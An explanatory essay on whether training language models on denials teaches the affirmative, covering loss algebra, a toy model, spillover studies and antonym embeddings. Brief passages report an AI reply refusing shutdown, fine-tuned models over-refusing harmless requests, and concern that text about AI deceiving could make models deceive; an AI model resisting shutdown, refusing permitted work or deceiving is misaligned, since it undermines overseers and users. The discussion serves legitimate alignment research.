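# Does training a language model on "X does not do Y" teach it that X does Y?

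## What the association argument says

According to the association argument, a language model trained on "X does not do Y" mainly learns to link X with Y, because the two appear together in the sentence and a single "not" is too weak to cancel the effect. If this is right, a denial repeated often enough in training text could work much like an assertion. For example, a company that filled its training data with "our assistant does not flatter users" might end up with an assistant that flatters users more.

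### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give two reasons for not using only whole words. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, put no spaces between words, so it is unclear where to divide the text. The number of different words also keeps growing as one collects more text, so any fixed list will lack some of them, but the missing words can be built from pieces. Most of that growth comes from nouns, verbs and adjectives, while function words such as "a" and "of" form a small and fairly stable set.

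Here, "content words" are the words that name a sentence's subject (X) and the act or property (Y). The "negation marker" is the word or affix that reverses the sentence's meaning, such as "not", "never" or the "n't" in "doesn't".

Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model computes a score for each token (1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your", −0.5 for "that"), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. One can get the model's answer to a yes-or-no question by entering the question as text and checking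 whether "yes" or "no" has the higher probability of coming next.

Training needs no teacher, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. The training program gives the model the true text up to some point and looks at the probability the model put on the token that actually follows. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

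If "all" comes next in the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If "that" comes next, it is about 2.53. The program averages these losses over a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average.

This loss has no term for truth, and it scores each token given the tokens before it. For example, training on "Marlow does not smoke", a sentence about an invented person, rewards the model for predicting "not" after "Marlow does" and "smoke" after "Marlow does not". It never directly rewards predicting "smoke" straight after "Marlow does".

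Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training run, and it uses general text, mostly from the web. Dolma, one open English collection, holds three trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set. In its plain form it uses the same loss, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as if the new data came at the end of the pretraining data. The association argument could hold more strongly for one than for the other. During pretraining the model is still learning what "not" does from an enormous number of examples, and any one sentence about Marlow has little effect. During fine-tuning an experimenter can train the model on hundreds of sentences about Marlow after it has already learned a good deal about negation.

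### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. "X does not do Y" and its affirmative counterpart, the same sentence without the negation marker, share all their content words.
2. Training raises the probability of whatever text the model trains on.
3. The negation marker is a small part of that text, often a single token.
4. So the link between X and Y, which the affirmative counterpart also contains, gains most from the training.

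The first premise is hard to dispute, though English complicates it slightly. Deleting "not" from "Marlow does not smoke" leaves "Marlow does smoke", which is grammatical but emphatic. The ordinary affirmative is "Marlow smokes", which drops "does" and changes the verb form. Sentences with "is" don't have this problem.

The second premise is true of next-token training, but training raises the probability of each token in its context, which is not the same as strengthening a general bond between any two words that share a sentence. Nothing in the loss specifically penalises "X does Y". *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty of this kind to BERT, an early model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its "unlikelihood" objective used negated sentences from ordinary text and penalised the model for giving probability to chosen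 words. BERT's average error rate on a set of negated fill-in-the-blank facts fell to 4%, so an explicit penalty helped a model of that generation to handle negation. It doesn't follow that ordinary training on a denial makes the affirmative sentence more probable, which is what the association argument needs.

The third premise is correct that "not" is one token among several, but a token's share of the sentence is a poor measure of its influence. Changing the 4 to a 9 in "The square root of 4 is" changes the right continuation from 2 to 3, and a model that predicts text well has to learn such differences. The loss also averages over positions, so "not" counts as much as "smoke".

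The argument's conclusion follows from its premises only if what the model learns about "smoke" after "Marlow does not" carries over to contexts without the "not", and if this spillover outweighs whatever the model learns about the "not" itself. Some spillover is very likely, since the same weights produce the predictions in both contexts, but its size depends on the model. The argument would be completely right about a system that only counted which words appear in the same stretch of text, because such a system couldn't record the denial. It would be wrong about a system that stored every context separately, since nothing would carry over. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, are neither kind of system.

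### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that "the link between X and Y gains most" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for the weakest meaning as evidence for the strongest.

On the **topic reading**, Y is more expected after training wherever X is the subject. The model has learned that smoking is something that comes up in connection with Marlow. On the **belief reading**, the model rates "X does Y" as more probable than it did before. On the **dominance reading**, "X does Y" gains more from the training than "X does not do Y" does, even though the second is the sentence the model trained on. If "gain" is the log probability of a sentence after training minus its log probability before, the dominance reading is the inequality

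gain("X does Y") > gain("X does not do Y").

The word "mainly" in the original claim seems to require this last reading, but much of the argument's plausibility probably comes from the first.

The words people expect can differ from what they believe. *What BERT is not* (2019) draws on a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, who measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word is unexpected. The responses indicated that participants expected "bird" after "A robin is a", and also after "A robin is not a", where it makes the sentence false. The participants presumably knew that a robin is a bird. Their early response followed the association between the two words, so it isn't good evidence of what they believed. Similarly, a language model that has learned to associate "Marlow" with "smoke" doesn't necessarily believe that Marlow smokes.

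Three tests of the trained model help to tell the readings apart: asking it "Does Marlow smoke?", having it continue "Marlow does ...", and having it continue "Marlow does not ...". The table gives the change expected under each reading, relative to the same model before training. The last row covers the rival view that the model learns the sentence as written.

| | "Does Marlow smoke?" | "Marlow does ..." | "Marlow does not ..." |
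|---|---|---|---|
| Topic reading | No prediction about "yes" against "no" | "smoke" becomes more probable | "smoke" becomes more probable |
| Belief reading | "Yes" becomes more probable | "smoke" becomes more probable | No prediction of its own |
| Dominance reading | "Yes" gains more than "no" | "smoke" gains more than "not smoke" | "smoke" gains less than it does after "Marlow does" |
| Sentence learned as written | "No" gains more than "yes" | "not" gains; "smoke" straight after "does" gains little or nothing | "smoke" becomes more probable |

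The third test is nearly useless on its own. Training directly rewards "smoke" after "Marlow does not", so almost everyone expects the word's probability to rise there, including people who think the model has fully understood the sentence. The second test is better, but it can't cleanly separate topic from belief. If words related to smoking have become more likely in sentences about Marlow, the string "Marlow does smoke" has become more likely too, whatever the model would answer if asked whether he smokes.

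Even on the direct question, the belief reading is weaker than it sounds. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that before training, the model has no information about Marlow and puts 10% on "yes", 10% on "no" and 80% on "I don't know". After training, it puts 20% on "yes", 70% on "no" and 10% on "I don't know". The probability of "yes" has doubled, so the belief reading is literally true. But "no" is now seven times as likely as before, and anyone looking at this model would say it had learned that Marlow doesn't smoke. A reported rise in "yes" therefore means little without the figure for "no".

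### Reading a negation and learning from one

A model can encounter the sentence "Marlow does not smoke" in its prompt, the text a user supplies, or in its training data. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it directly while answering. If the model was trained on the sentence, it may be asked about Marlow later, when the sentence is no longer available. Prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are temporary values inside the network. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, it doesn't update the weights. Training does, and the weights persist.

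Popular versions of the association argument tend to confuse the effect of a negated statement in a prompt with its effect as training data. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) examines the prompt version. To follow the instruction "do not mention X", a model has to activate some internal representation of X, which might make X more likely to appear in the output. This may well happen, but it concerns a model with the instruction in its prompt and leaves open what the same words would do as training data. An older paper, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), compared the words that BERT and other models predicted for "Einstein born in" and "Einstein not born in", along with many other such pairs, and concluded that the models distinguished the positive and negative versions poorly. That result also concerns how models handled negation in their input, rather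 than what they learned from training on it, and the models are now very old.

A model can be much better at using information in its prompt than information it was fine-tuned on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in both ways. One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities, such as a Daphne Barrington who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test reversed the order by giving the model the description and asking it to choose the right name from a list that included three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After plain fine-tuning on the dataset, it was almost never right, which is far worse than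 guessing. It picked names that had appeared as completions in training, whatever the question was.

That result is about reversing a fact, not negating one, so it can't settle this question directly. It does show that a model's good performance with a sentence in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will learn sensibly from training on the same sentence. The model's pull towards trained completions regardless of context is also the kind of failure we would expect from the association argument. However, Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the prompt with made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. They also got much better results when they had a model write rephrasings and inferences from the training data and added these to the fine-tuning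 data.

Still, how a model reads a sentence affects what it can learn from it, because during training it processes each sentence with the same network it uses to process a prompt. If its internal state were the same after "Marlow does not" as after "Marlow does", it could not learn different continuations for the two. So a model has to be able to register the "not" to learn the denial properly, but Lampinen and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that this is enough.

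### Text about AI

The question has some practical importance because language models train on a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that this writing might help bring about what it describes. He argued that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. In the comments he added that training on text to the effect that "AI deceives" might make the AI deceive, for instance by strengthening the circuits involved. His worry is about assertions, but the association argument would extend it to denials, so that "AI systems do not deceive their users" would do some of the same harm. It would also cast doubt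 on a remedy suggested by a commenter on the post, Knight Lee, who proposed adding remarks to the dangerous texts in which a good AI deplores what happens in them. This can only work if a model learns from the disavowal as well as from what is disavowed. Turner told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real; researchers have since tested it by experiment. Others doubt that it matters much. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and adds that if the effect proved serious, AI companies should clean their data rather than people stop discussing the risk. Turner agrees on that point, and added a notice to his post asking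 readers to intervene on AI training and not on human conversations.

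## What one training step on a negated sentence changes

Training on "Marlow does not smoke" makes that sentence more probable. The dispute is about how it changes the probability of "Marlow does smoke", a sentence the training text doesn't contain. Much of the answer can be worked out with algebra before looking at any experiment.

### Splitting the two sentences

By the chain rule, the probability of a string of tokens is a product in which each token contributes its probability given the tokens before it. Both sentences start with "Marlow does", so only the rest matters. For the negated sentence:

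P(not smoke | Marlow does) = P(not | Marlow does) × P(smoke | Marlow does not)

Training pushes up both probabilities on the right directly.

The affirmative sentence needs more care, because "smoke" and "not" compete for the same position after "Marlow does". It helps to split off the chance that "not" stays out of that position:

P(smoke | Marlow does) = [1 − P(not | Marlow does)] × P(smoke | Marlow does, no "not" next)

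The bracket shrinks because "not" takes probability from the other words. The remaining term is the probability of "smoke" in the affirmative frame, which is the context "Marlow does" given that the next word isn't "not". The training sentence contains no example of this frame. Apart from a slight reshuffling among the words that "not" displaces, the probability of "smoke" in this frame can change only through spillover from "Marlow does not".

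Training on the denial therefore lowers the probability of the affirmative sentence through competition and may raise it through spillover. The belief reading, on which "X does Y" becomes more probable than before, requires the spillover to outweigh the competition. The dominance reading requires much more spillover. "Smoke" would have to gain more in the affirmative frame, which the model did not train on, than after "Marlow does not", which it did. The difference would also have to be large enough to offset the rise of "not". That can happen, for instance if "smoke" was already almost certain after "Marlow does not" and had no room left to rise, but it would be odd to expect it in general.

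Training makes the ordinary affirmative "Marlow smokes" less likely in much the same way, but one token earlier, where "does" takes probability from "smokes". For the question "Does Marlow smoke?", the answers "yes" and "no" follow a context that never occurs in the training sentence, so there is no direct competition. Any change in the answer, including the rise in "no" that we would want, has to come from spillover.

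### A formula for spillover

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the central formula in full:

Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here x is the context the model trained on, and x′ is the context we are asking about. The left side lists the change in each vocabulary token's log probability of following x′, and the y in G is the token that followed x in training. The derivation combines two slopes: how the weights change when the model trains on x, and how the prediction after x′ changes with the weights. It ignores curvature, which leaves an error of order η², so it is accurate only for small steps.

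The learning rate η sets the size of the step. G is the gap between the prediction and the target. If the model gave "smoke" a probability of 0.5 after "Marlow does not", the entry for "smoke" is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the entry for any other word is the probability the model gave it. Because of the minus sign at the front of the formula, the step pushes "smoke" up and every other word down. A token that the model already predicted with near certainty produces almost no push.

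K measures how much the two contexts share. For each context, one takes the gradient of the logits (the raw scores that go into softmax) with respect to all the model's weights, and then multiplies the two gradients together. If the predictions after x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large and a push at x arrives at x′ nearly intact. If they depend on different weights, K is close to zero. K can also be negative, and then a push up at x arrives as a push down. (The technical name for K is the empirical neural tangent kernel.)

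A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. It subtracts the average push, weighted by the current probabilities after x′. Raising every logit equally would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged, and a word that is already nearly certain can barely become more likely.

A whole sentence contributes one such term for each of its tokens. In the context "Marlow does", the term for "not" pushes "smoke" down, and it acts at full strength because it comes from exactly this context. The term for "smoke" comes from "Marlow does not", so its effect in the context "Marlow does" depends on K for these two contexts, which differ by a single "not". The association argument works only if this K is large and positive. If the model learns the sentence as written, K should be near zero or negative.

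Ren illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one deliberately large update on an image of a 4, the network gives the label "4" more probability for a 9, which looks similar, and barely changes its answer for a 0. The association argument predicts this kind of error, in which a label that is correct for one image spreads to a similar image for which it is wrong. With further training, the effect builds up for a while, then gradually vanishes as the network converges. But a digit data set contains many correctly labelled 9s that correct the mistake, whereas a training set of denials about Marlow might contain no examples that do so.

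### A toy model

A toy model, small enough to work through by hand, completes "Marlow does" in two steps. The first step either adds "not", with a starting probability of 0.1, or leaves it out. The second step picks the verb, which is either "smoke" or something else. The logit of "smoke" is s after "Marlow does" and s + b after "Marlow does not", so s measures how well "smoke" goes with Marlow and b measures how much "not" changes that. Both start at 0, which gives "smoke" a probability of 0.5 with or without "not". The starting probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.450 for "Marlow does smoke" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050 for "Marlow does not smoke".

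We now train the model on "Marlow does not smoke" with a learning rate of 1, much larger than in practice, to make the changes easy to see. Each parameter used in a prediction rises by one minus the probability of the correct token. The logit of "not" rises by 0.9, which takes its probability from 0.1 to 0.215. Both s and b rise by 0.5. Only s affects the affirmative frame, so the probability of "smoke" there rises from 0.5 to 0.622. In the negated frame, where both apply, it rises to 0.731. The probability of the affirmative sentence is now 0.785 × 0.622, or about 0.489, and that of the negated sentence is 0.215 × 0.731, or about 0.157.

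In the second step the logit of "not" rises by another 0.785, and its probability reaches 0.375. "Smoke" already had a higher probability before this step, so s and b rise by only 0.269 each. The probability of "smoke" is now 0.68 in the affirmative frame and 0.82 in the negated one. The probability of the whole affirmative sentence has fallen to about 0.427, and that of the negated sentence has risen to about 0.308. A third step would make the negated sentence more likely than the affirmative one, at 0.459 against 0.340.

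The belief reading is true after one step, when the probability of "Marlow does smoke" has risen from 0.450 to 0.489, but false after two, when it is lower than at the start. The dominance reading is false at both steps, because the log probability of the negated sentence has risen by 1.14 after one step and 1.82 after two, while that of the affirmative sentence has changed by only +0.08 and −0.05. The topic reading holds at both steps within each frame, since "smoke" keeps becoming more probable with or without "not". It holds only for the first step if measured by the raw probability of "smoke" straight after "Marlow does".

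The reversal at the second step depends on the starting values. For very small steps, this model makes the affirmative sentence more probable whenever

(1 − p₊)(1 − p₋) > q(1 − q)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of "smoke" in the affirmative and negated frames and q is the probability of "not". The right side can never exceed 0.25. The left side starts at 0.25 here, but for a verb that is only one of thousands of candidates it starts close to 1. Suppose "smoke" begins at 0.01 in both frames instead of 0.50. The affirmative sentence then climbs from 0.009 to 0.058 over four steps before it begins to fall. The belief reading holds the whole time, and the sentence has become more than six times as probable. Over the same four steps, however, the negated sentence goes from 0.001 to 0.506, which is almost nine times as probable as the affirmative one.

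All of this assumes that the two frames share the parameter s, which makes K between them 1. We can change only that assumption. If each frame has its own parameter, K is 0. If both frames use a single parameter w with opposite signs, so that the logit of "smoke" is w in the affirmative frame and −w in the negated one, K is −1.

| Model | Steps | "smoke" in the affirmative frame | "Marlow does smoke" | "Marlow does not smoke" |
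|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Shared parameter (K = 1) | 1 | 0.622 | 0.489 | 0.157 |
| Shared parameter (K = 1) | 2 | 0.683 | 0.427 | 0.308 |
| Separate parameters (K = 0) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.134 |
| Separate parameters (K = 0) | 2 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.265 |
| Opposite signs (K = −1) | 1 | 0.378 | 0.297 | 0.134 |
| Opposite signs (K = −1) | 2 | 0.294 | 0.184 | 0.265 |

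With separate parameters, learning to predict "smoke" in the negated frame doesn't affect its probability in the affirmative frame, and the affirmative sentence becomes less likely only because "not" becomes more likely. With opposite signs, training on "Marlow does not smoke" also lowers the probability of "smoke" in the affirmative frame, which is the right inference. The training sentence is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from its wording which one applies.

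The shared model also predicts the training sentence slightly better than the other two after the same number of steps (0.308 against 0.265), because training adjusts two parameters that improve the prediction rather than one. So the loss on this sentence does not penalize spillover. Only other text can do that, by including sentences that a model with too much sharing predicts badly.

### What an additive model cannot express

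The shared model has a more serious limitation than spillover. Its logits are sums, so "not" shifts the logit of "smoke" by the same amount, b, for every subject. Suppose that Marlow smokes and a second invented person, Vera, does not. A model that has learned both facts should give "smoke" a lower probability after "Marlow does not" than after "Marlow does", which requires a negative b. It should do the opposite for Vera, which requires a positive b, so the shared model cannot represent both facts. To represent both, a model needs a term that depends on the subject and "not" together, which a transformer can compute.

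This matters because there is good evidence that networks learn sums before they learn combinations. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified form of attention whose weights don't depend on the input. With a single layer, each context word contributes separately to the score of the missing word, as in a full-size version of the additive toy model. Adding a second layer and squaring the values between the two lets the scores also depend on pairs of context words. Counting the predicted word, these are three-way interactions, which is what "Marlow", "not" and "smoke" require. In general, n layers can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens.

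Rende and colleagues first trained such networks on artificial sequences with four-way interactions. The three-layer network's error fell in stages. It levelled off at the lowest error possible with two-way interactions, then at the lowest possible with three-way ones, before the network learned the full four-way pattern. At first only the last layer's weights changed. Skip connections carry the input past the earlier layers, so these weights act on the input words directly and can fit the additive part on their own.

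They then tested ordinary transformers on *TinyStories*, a set of simple children's stories. They generated "clones" of the stories that preserved interactions only up to a chosen order, trained a four-layer BERT-type model on the real stories, and measured its error on the clones during training. The error hardly changed after 10,000 training steps on the clone with three-way interactions, and it levelled off after about 30,000 on the nine-way clone. On clones with higher-order interactions, it was still falling when training ended. A two-layer GPT-type model, which predicts the next token as current chatbots do, learned the interactions in the same sequence, and its error on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps. The sampling method may leave traces of the original stories in the clones, but the same sequence appeared on a second data set, drawn from Wikipedia.

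Larger models seem to start in the same way. Belrose and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia models first learn how often each token occurs and then which tokens tend to follow which. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes this as part of a general pattern in which networks fit the simplest statistics of their data first and add more complex structure later.

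I think this supports the association argument for an early stage of pretraining. A network that has learned only additive statistics cannot store Marlow's denial as a denial. At best, it can link "Marlow" with "smoke" and with "not" separately. But three-way interactions are still among the simple ones, and even the small models in these experiments had learned what they could about them long before training ended. The experiments also don't measure negation specifically. A model could learn many three-way patterns without learning the one that connects a subject, a "not" and a verb, so one has to check its accuracy on negation directly over the course of pretraining.

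These networks all started from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model. When such a model is first trained on a sentence about Marlow, it could immediately apply what it has already learned about "not". It could also begin with a crude association between the new name and the new verb, and refine it later if that is needed to fit the data. Which of these happens again depends on K.

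### How much related contexts share in real models

One reason to expect a fairly large K between "Marlow does" and "Marlow does not" is that many of the same verbs can follow both. Knowing that Marlow is a sailor or a surgeon helps to predict the verb in either case, and a model that reuses this knowledge needs fewer examples than one that learns it separately for each phrase. This supports the topic reading, and it applies even to a model that understands negation.

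Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated K between harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program. They fine-tuned three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals as the answers. The models learned to refuse most harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of the requests that only sounded harmful. K was high and stayed roughly constant throughout the fine-tuning. This looks like a clear case of training on some prompts affecting a model's responses to others that share surface features but differ in meaning.

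The same work also shows that K can change while the words stay the same. Lu and colleagues added a training stage before refusal training that pushed apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that this must lower an upper bound on K, and in their experiments the refusal training then spilled over less, with little loss of safety. Their estimates of K are approximate and cover only the first token of the reply, and prompts about killing processes aren't minimal pairs that differ by a "not". Still, if a model's representations of two contexts are far enough apart, shared vocabulary need not cause much spillover. So for negation, it matters how differently the model represents a sentence with "not" and one without.

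Ren's fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence on how spillover changes during training. He fine-tuned models with 410 million to about 3 billion parameters on 5,000 answers to prompts, and tracked the probability of related answers that were not in the training set. The trained answers became steadily more probable. Rephrasings of them became more probable at first and then less so, while ungrammatical strings lost probability throughout. Ren's explanation is that training raises the probability of a similar answer through what it shares with the trained one, but also lowers it because the trained answer takes probability from everything else. As the trained answer becomes more certain, G shrinks and the upward effect fades. The probability of the toy model's affirmative sentence rose from 0.450 to 0.489 and then fell to 0.427 for the same reason.

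When Ren paired a prompt with the correct answer to a different training prompt, the probability of that mismatched answer kept rising for as long as training continued, instead of falling back. Training made those words more likely after their own prompt, and some of that increase carried over to a prompt where they made no sense. This is worrying for denials, since training on hundreds of them would also repeatedly make the same content words more likely. But the mismatched answer is a complete string that the model has trained on, whereas the affirmative counterpart of a denial is not, and the model would have to leave out the "not" to produce it.

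In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how adding a given text to a model's training data would change its output, to find which training texts most affect a given output. One test case was an AI assistant's reply that it does not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but otherwise had little to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the reply but had related themes, such as a man's struggle to survive in a desert. If this pattern is general, shared words matter less for spillover as models grow, and an argument that relies on them gets weaker.

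They also found that a text had almost no influence when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, even though it contained the same words. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that appearing together is enough to link two phrases. It suggests that spillover can be very sensitive to form, so a "not" in the middle of a sentence might block more of it than the association argument implies. This is only indirect evidence, though, because word order and negation are different things.

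Influence estimates also have limits. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on small models by training each model with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The texts with high scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. A text can score highly because it shares some other feature with the output. Their comparison with BM25, a standard search method that matches words, also illustrates the association argument. BM25 normally discards function words such as "not", but they had to keep these words because some of their test pairs differed only in a function word and would otherwise have looked identical.

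### Do the content words outweigh the marker?

How much training on a token changes another prediction depends on how surprising the token was (G) and how much its context shares with that prediction's context (K), not on how much of the sentence the token takes up. In the toy model's first step, "not" had a probability of 0.1 and "smoke" had 0.5. Their losses were 2.30 and 0.69, so "not" accounted for about three quarters of the total. If "smoke" had started at 0.01, its loss would have been 4.61, and the share from "not" would have been only a third.

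In real English, the prediction error from a negation may come before the "not". People rarely write "Marlow does smoke", so a model that has read "Marlow does" will often already predict "not". Much of the signal that the sentence is a denial comes from "does" appearing where "smokes" could have, so counting only the "not" understates what the model learns about the negation.

The argument is most likely to hold when every sentence in a fine-tuning set is a denial. After a few dozen examples of "Marlow does not ...", the model predicts the "does not" with near certainty and its G is close to zero, while each new verb is still hard to predict. From then on, nearly all the learning is about the content words, because the marker has become predictable and not because there is only one of it. The affirmative sentence "Marlow does smoke" may still be very improbable, because "not" takes almost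 all the probability after "Marlow does". Any harm would be more likely to show up where "not" isn't competing for the same position, for example in the answer to a direct question or in a story about Marlow's evening.

Training would have a different effect if the set mixed denials with true affirmative sentences about Marlow. The model would also have to predict that Marlow does drink and does gamble, so it could no longer assume the "not", and it would lose accuracy if it treated the verbs that follow "does" and "does not" as interchangeable. The affirmative sentences would then play the same role as the correctly labelled 9s in the digit classifier's training.

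## Antonyms in word embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a longer text. In many sets of word embeddings, "hot" lies very close to "cold". This well-known fact is one reason the association argument sounds plausible, because it suggests that a model trained on text learns which words go together and misses what the text asserted. That is largely true of the older models that produce these embeddings, but the fact is weaker evidence about modern language models than it might seem.

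### How neighbouring words become vectors

Most word embeddings rely on the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Someone who has never seen the word "tamarillo" could guess from "she peeled a tamarillo and ate it" that a tamarillo is a fruit, because "orange" appears in the same kind of sentence.

Skip-gram, a popular method from 2013, turns this idea into a training task. A program slides a window along the text and pairs each word with the words around it. With a window of five words on each side, "Marlow does not smoke" gives the pairs Marlow–not and Marlow–smoke, among others. For each real pair, the program also makes k false ones by drawing the second word at random. Every word has one vector, w, for its role at the centre of the window and another, c, for its role as a neighbour. The model's estimate that a pair is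 real is

P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

where w·c is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Training raises w·c for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for random ones.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. If the vectors are long enough for every w·c to take its own value, one can solve for the best value of each pair separately, and the answer is

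w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ] = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

Here # is a count and |D| is the total number of pairs. In practice the result is only approximate, because the vectors have a few hundred entries and the vocabulary can have well over 100,000 words. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on English Wikipedia, trained skip-gram models missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6% to 39%, depending on the settings.

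Suppose a text yields 1,000,000 pairs. X occurs in 1,000 of them, Y in 2,000, and both in 20. Chance would give 2 such pairs, so X and Y occur together ten times as often as expected, which is a PMI of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Another 20 X–Y pairs, all from denials, would double the count to 40 and raise the PMI to about 4.3 bits, just as 20 pairs from assertions would. If k is 5, the model's estimate that X–Y is a real pair would rise from 0.67 to 0.80.

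Skip-gram counts X and Y as a pair whether or not the sentence is negated, so the topic reading, on which Y becomes more expected wherever X is the subject, holds by construction. The two stronger readings don't really apply, because skip-gram doesn't assign probabilities to whole sentences. It includes the "not" only in separate pairs, X–not and not–Y. Like the additive toy model, it has no term that combines the subject, the "not" and the verb.

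The "not" can also affect the count by pushing words apart. Levy and Goldberg used a window of two words on each side, so "Marlow does not smoke" wouldn't link "Marlow" to "smoke", which is three positions away. "Marlow smokes" would link "Marlow" to "smokes".

### Why opposites end up close together

PMI measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. But whether two words have similar vectors depends mostly on whether they tend to occur with the same other words. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the words around the two adjectives are identical.

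In *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013), Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues measured both properties in the British National Corpus. They took 1,358 pairs of contrasting words from WordNet, a lexical database, and matched each with a synonym pair and a random pair. For example, they matched "agitation" and "calmness" with the synonyms "agitation" and "ferment". The random pairs used words of similar frequency.

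| Word pairs | PMI: mean (standard deviation) | Similarity of contexts: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | 1.471 (2.255) | 0.064 (0.071) |
| Synonyms | 0.412 (1.110) | 0.056 (0.057) |
| Random | 0.032 (0.236) | 0.036 (0.034) |

On average, contrasting words had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms did. The difference is statistically significant but only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so a single pair's score is almost useless for telling whether the words are opposites or synonyms. Contrasting pairs probably have high PMI because writers like to put opposites side by side to bring out the contrast, not because the words have similar contexts.

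Skip-gram vectors do a little better. In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) trained them on 14.5 billion tokens of web text and scored 2,100 word pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Plain skip-gram reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66. The AUC is roughly the chance that a random synonym pair scores higher than a random antonym pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding synonyms and antonyms to the training objective raised the AUC to 0.90 for adjectives, 0.81 for verbs and 0.72 for nouns, but that information came from dictionaries rather than the running text.

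### What cosine similarity hides

Text does contain some clues that distinguish a word from its antonym. Nguyen and colleagues point out that "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", while "rumor" occurs with "informal" but not with "formal". People can use such clues. In a 1989 experiment that Mohammad and colleagues describe, participants saw sentences with an adjective removed, and most did not confuse the missing word with its opposite.

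Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, found that ordinary embeddings preserve some information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms. They trained a classifier to label pairs of unmodified word vectors as synonyms or antonyms, and its accuracy on new pairs was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the embeddings. They then trained a small network to map the vectors into a space where synonyms are closer together and antonyms further apart, which raised accuracy to between 0.75 and 0.88. No word in the 14,788 test pairs appeared in the training pairs, so the network could not have memorised the answers. The best results came from FastText, which builds vectors partly from pieces of words, so prefixes like "un-" may have helped.

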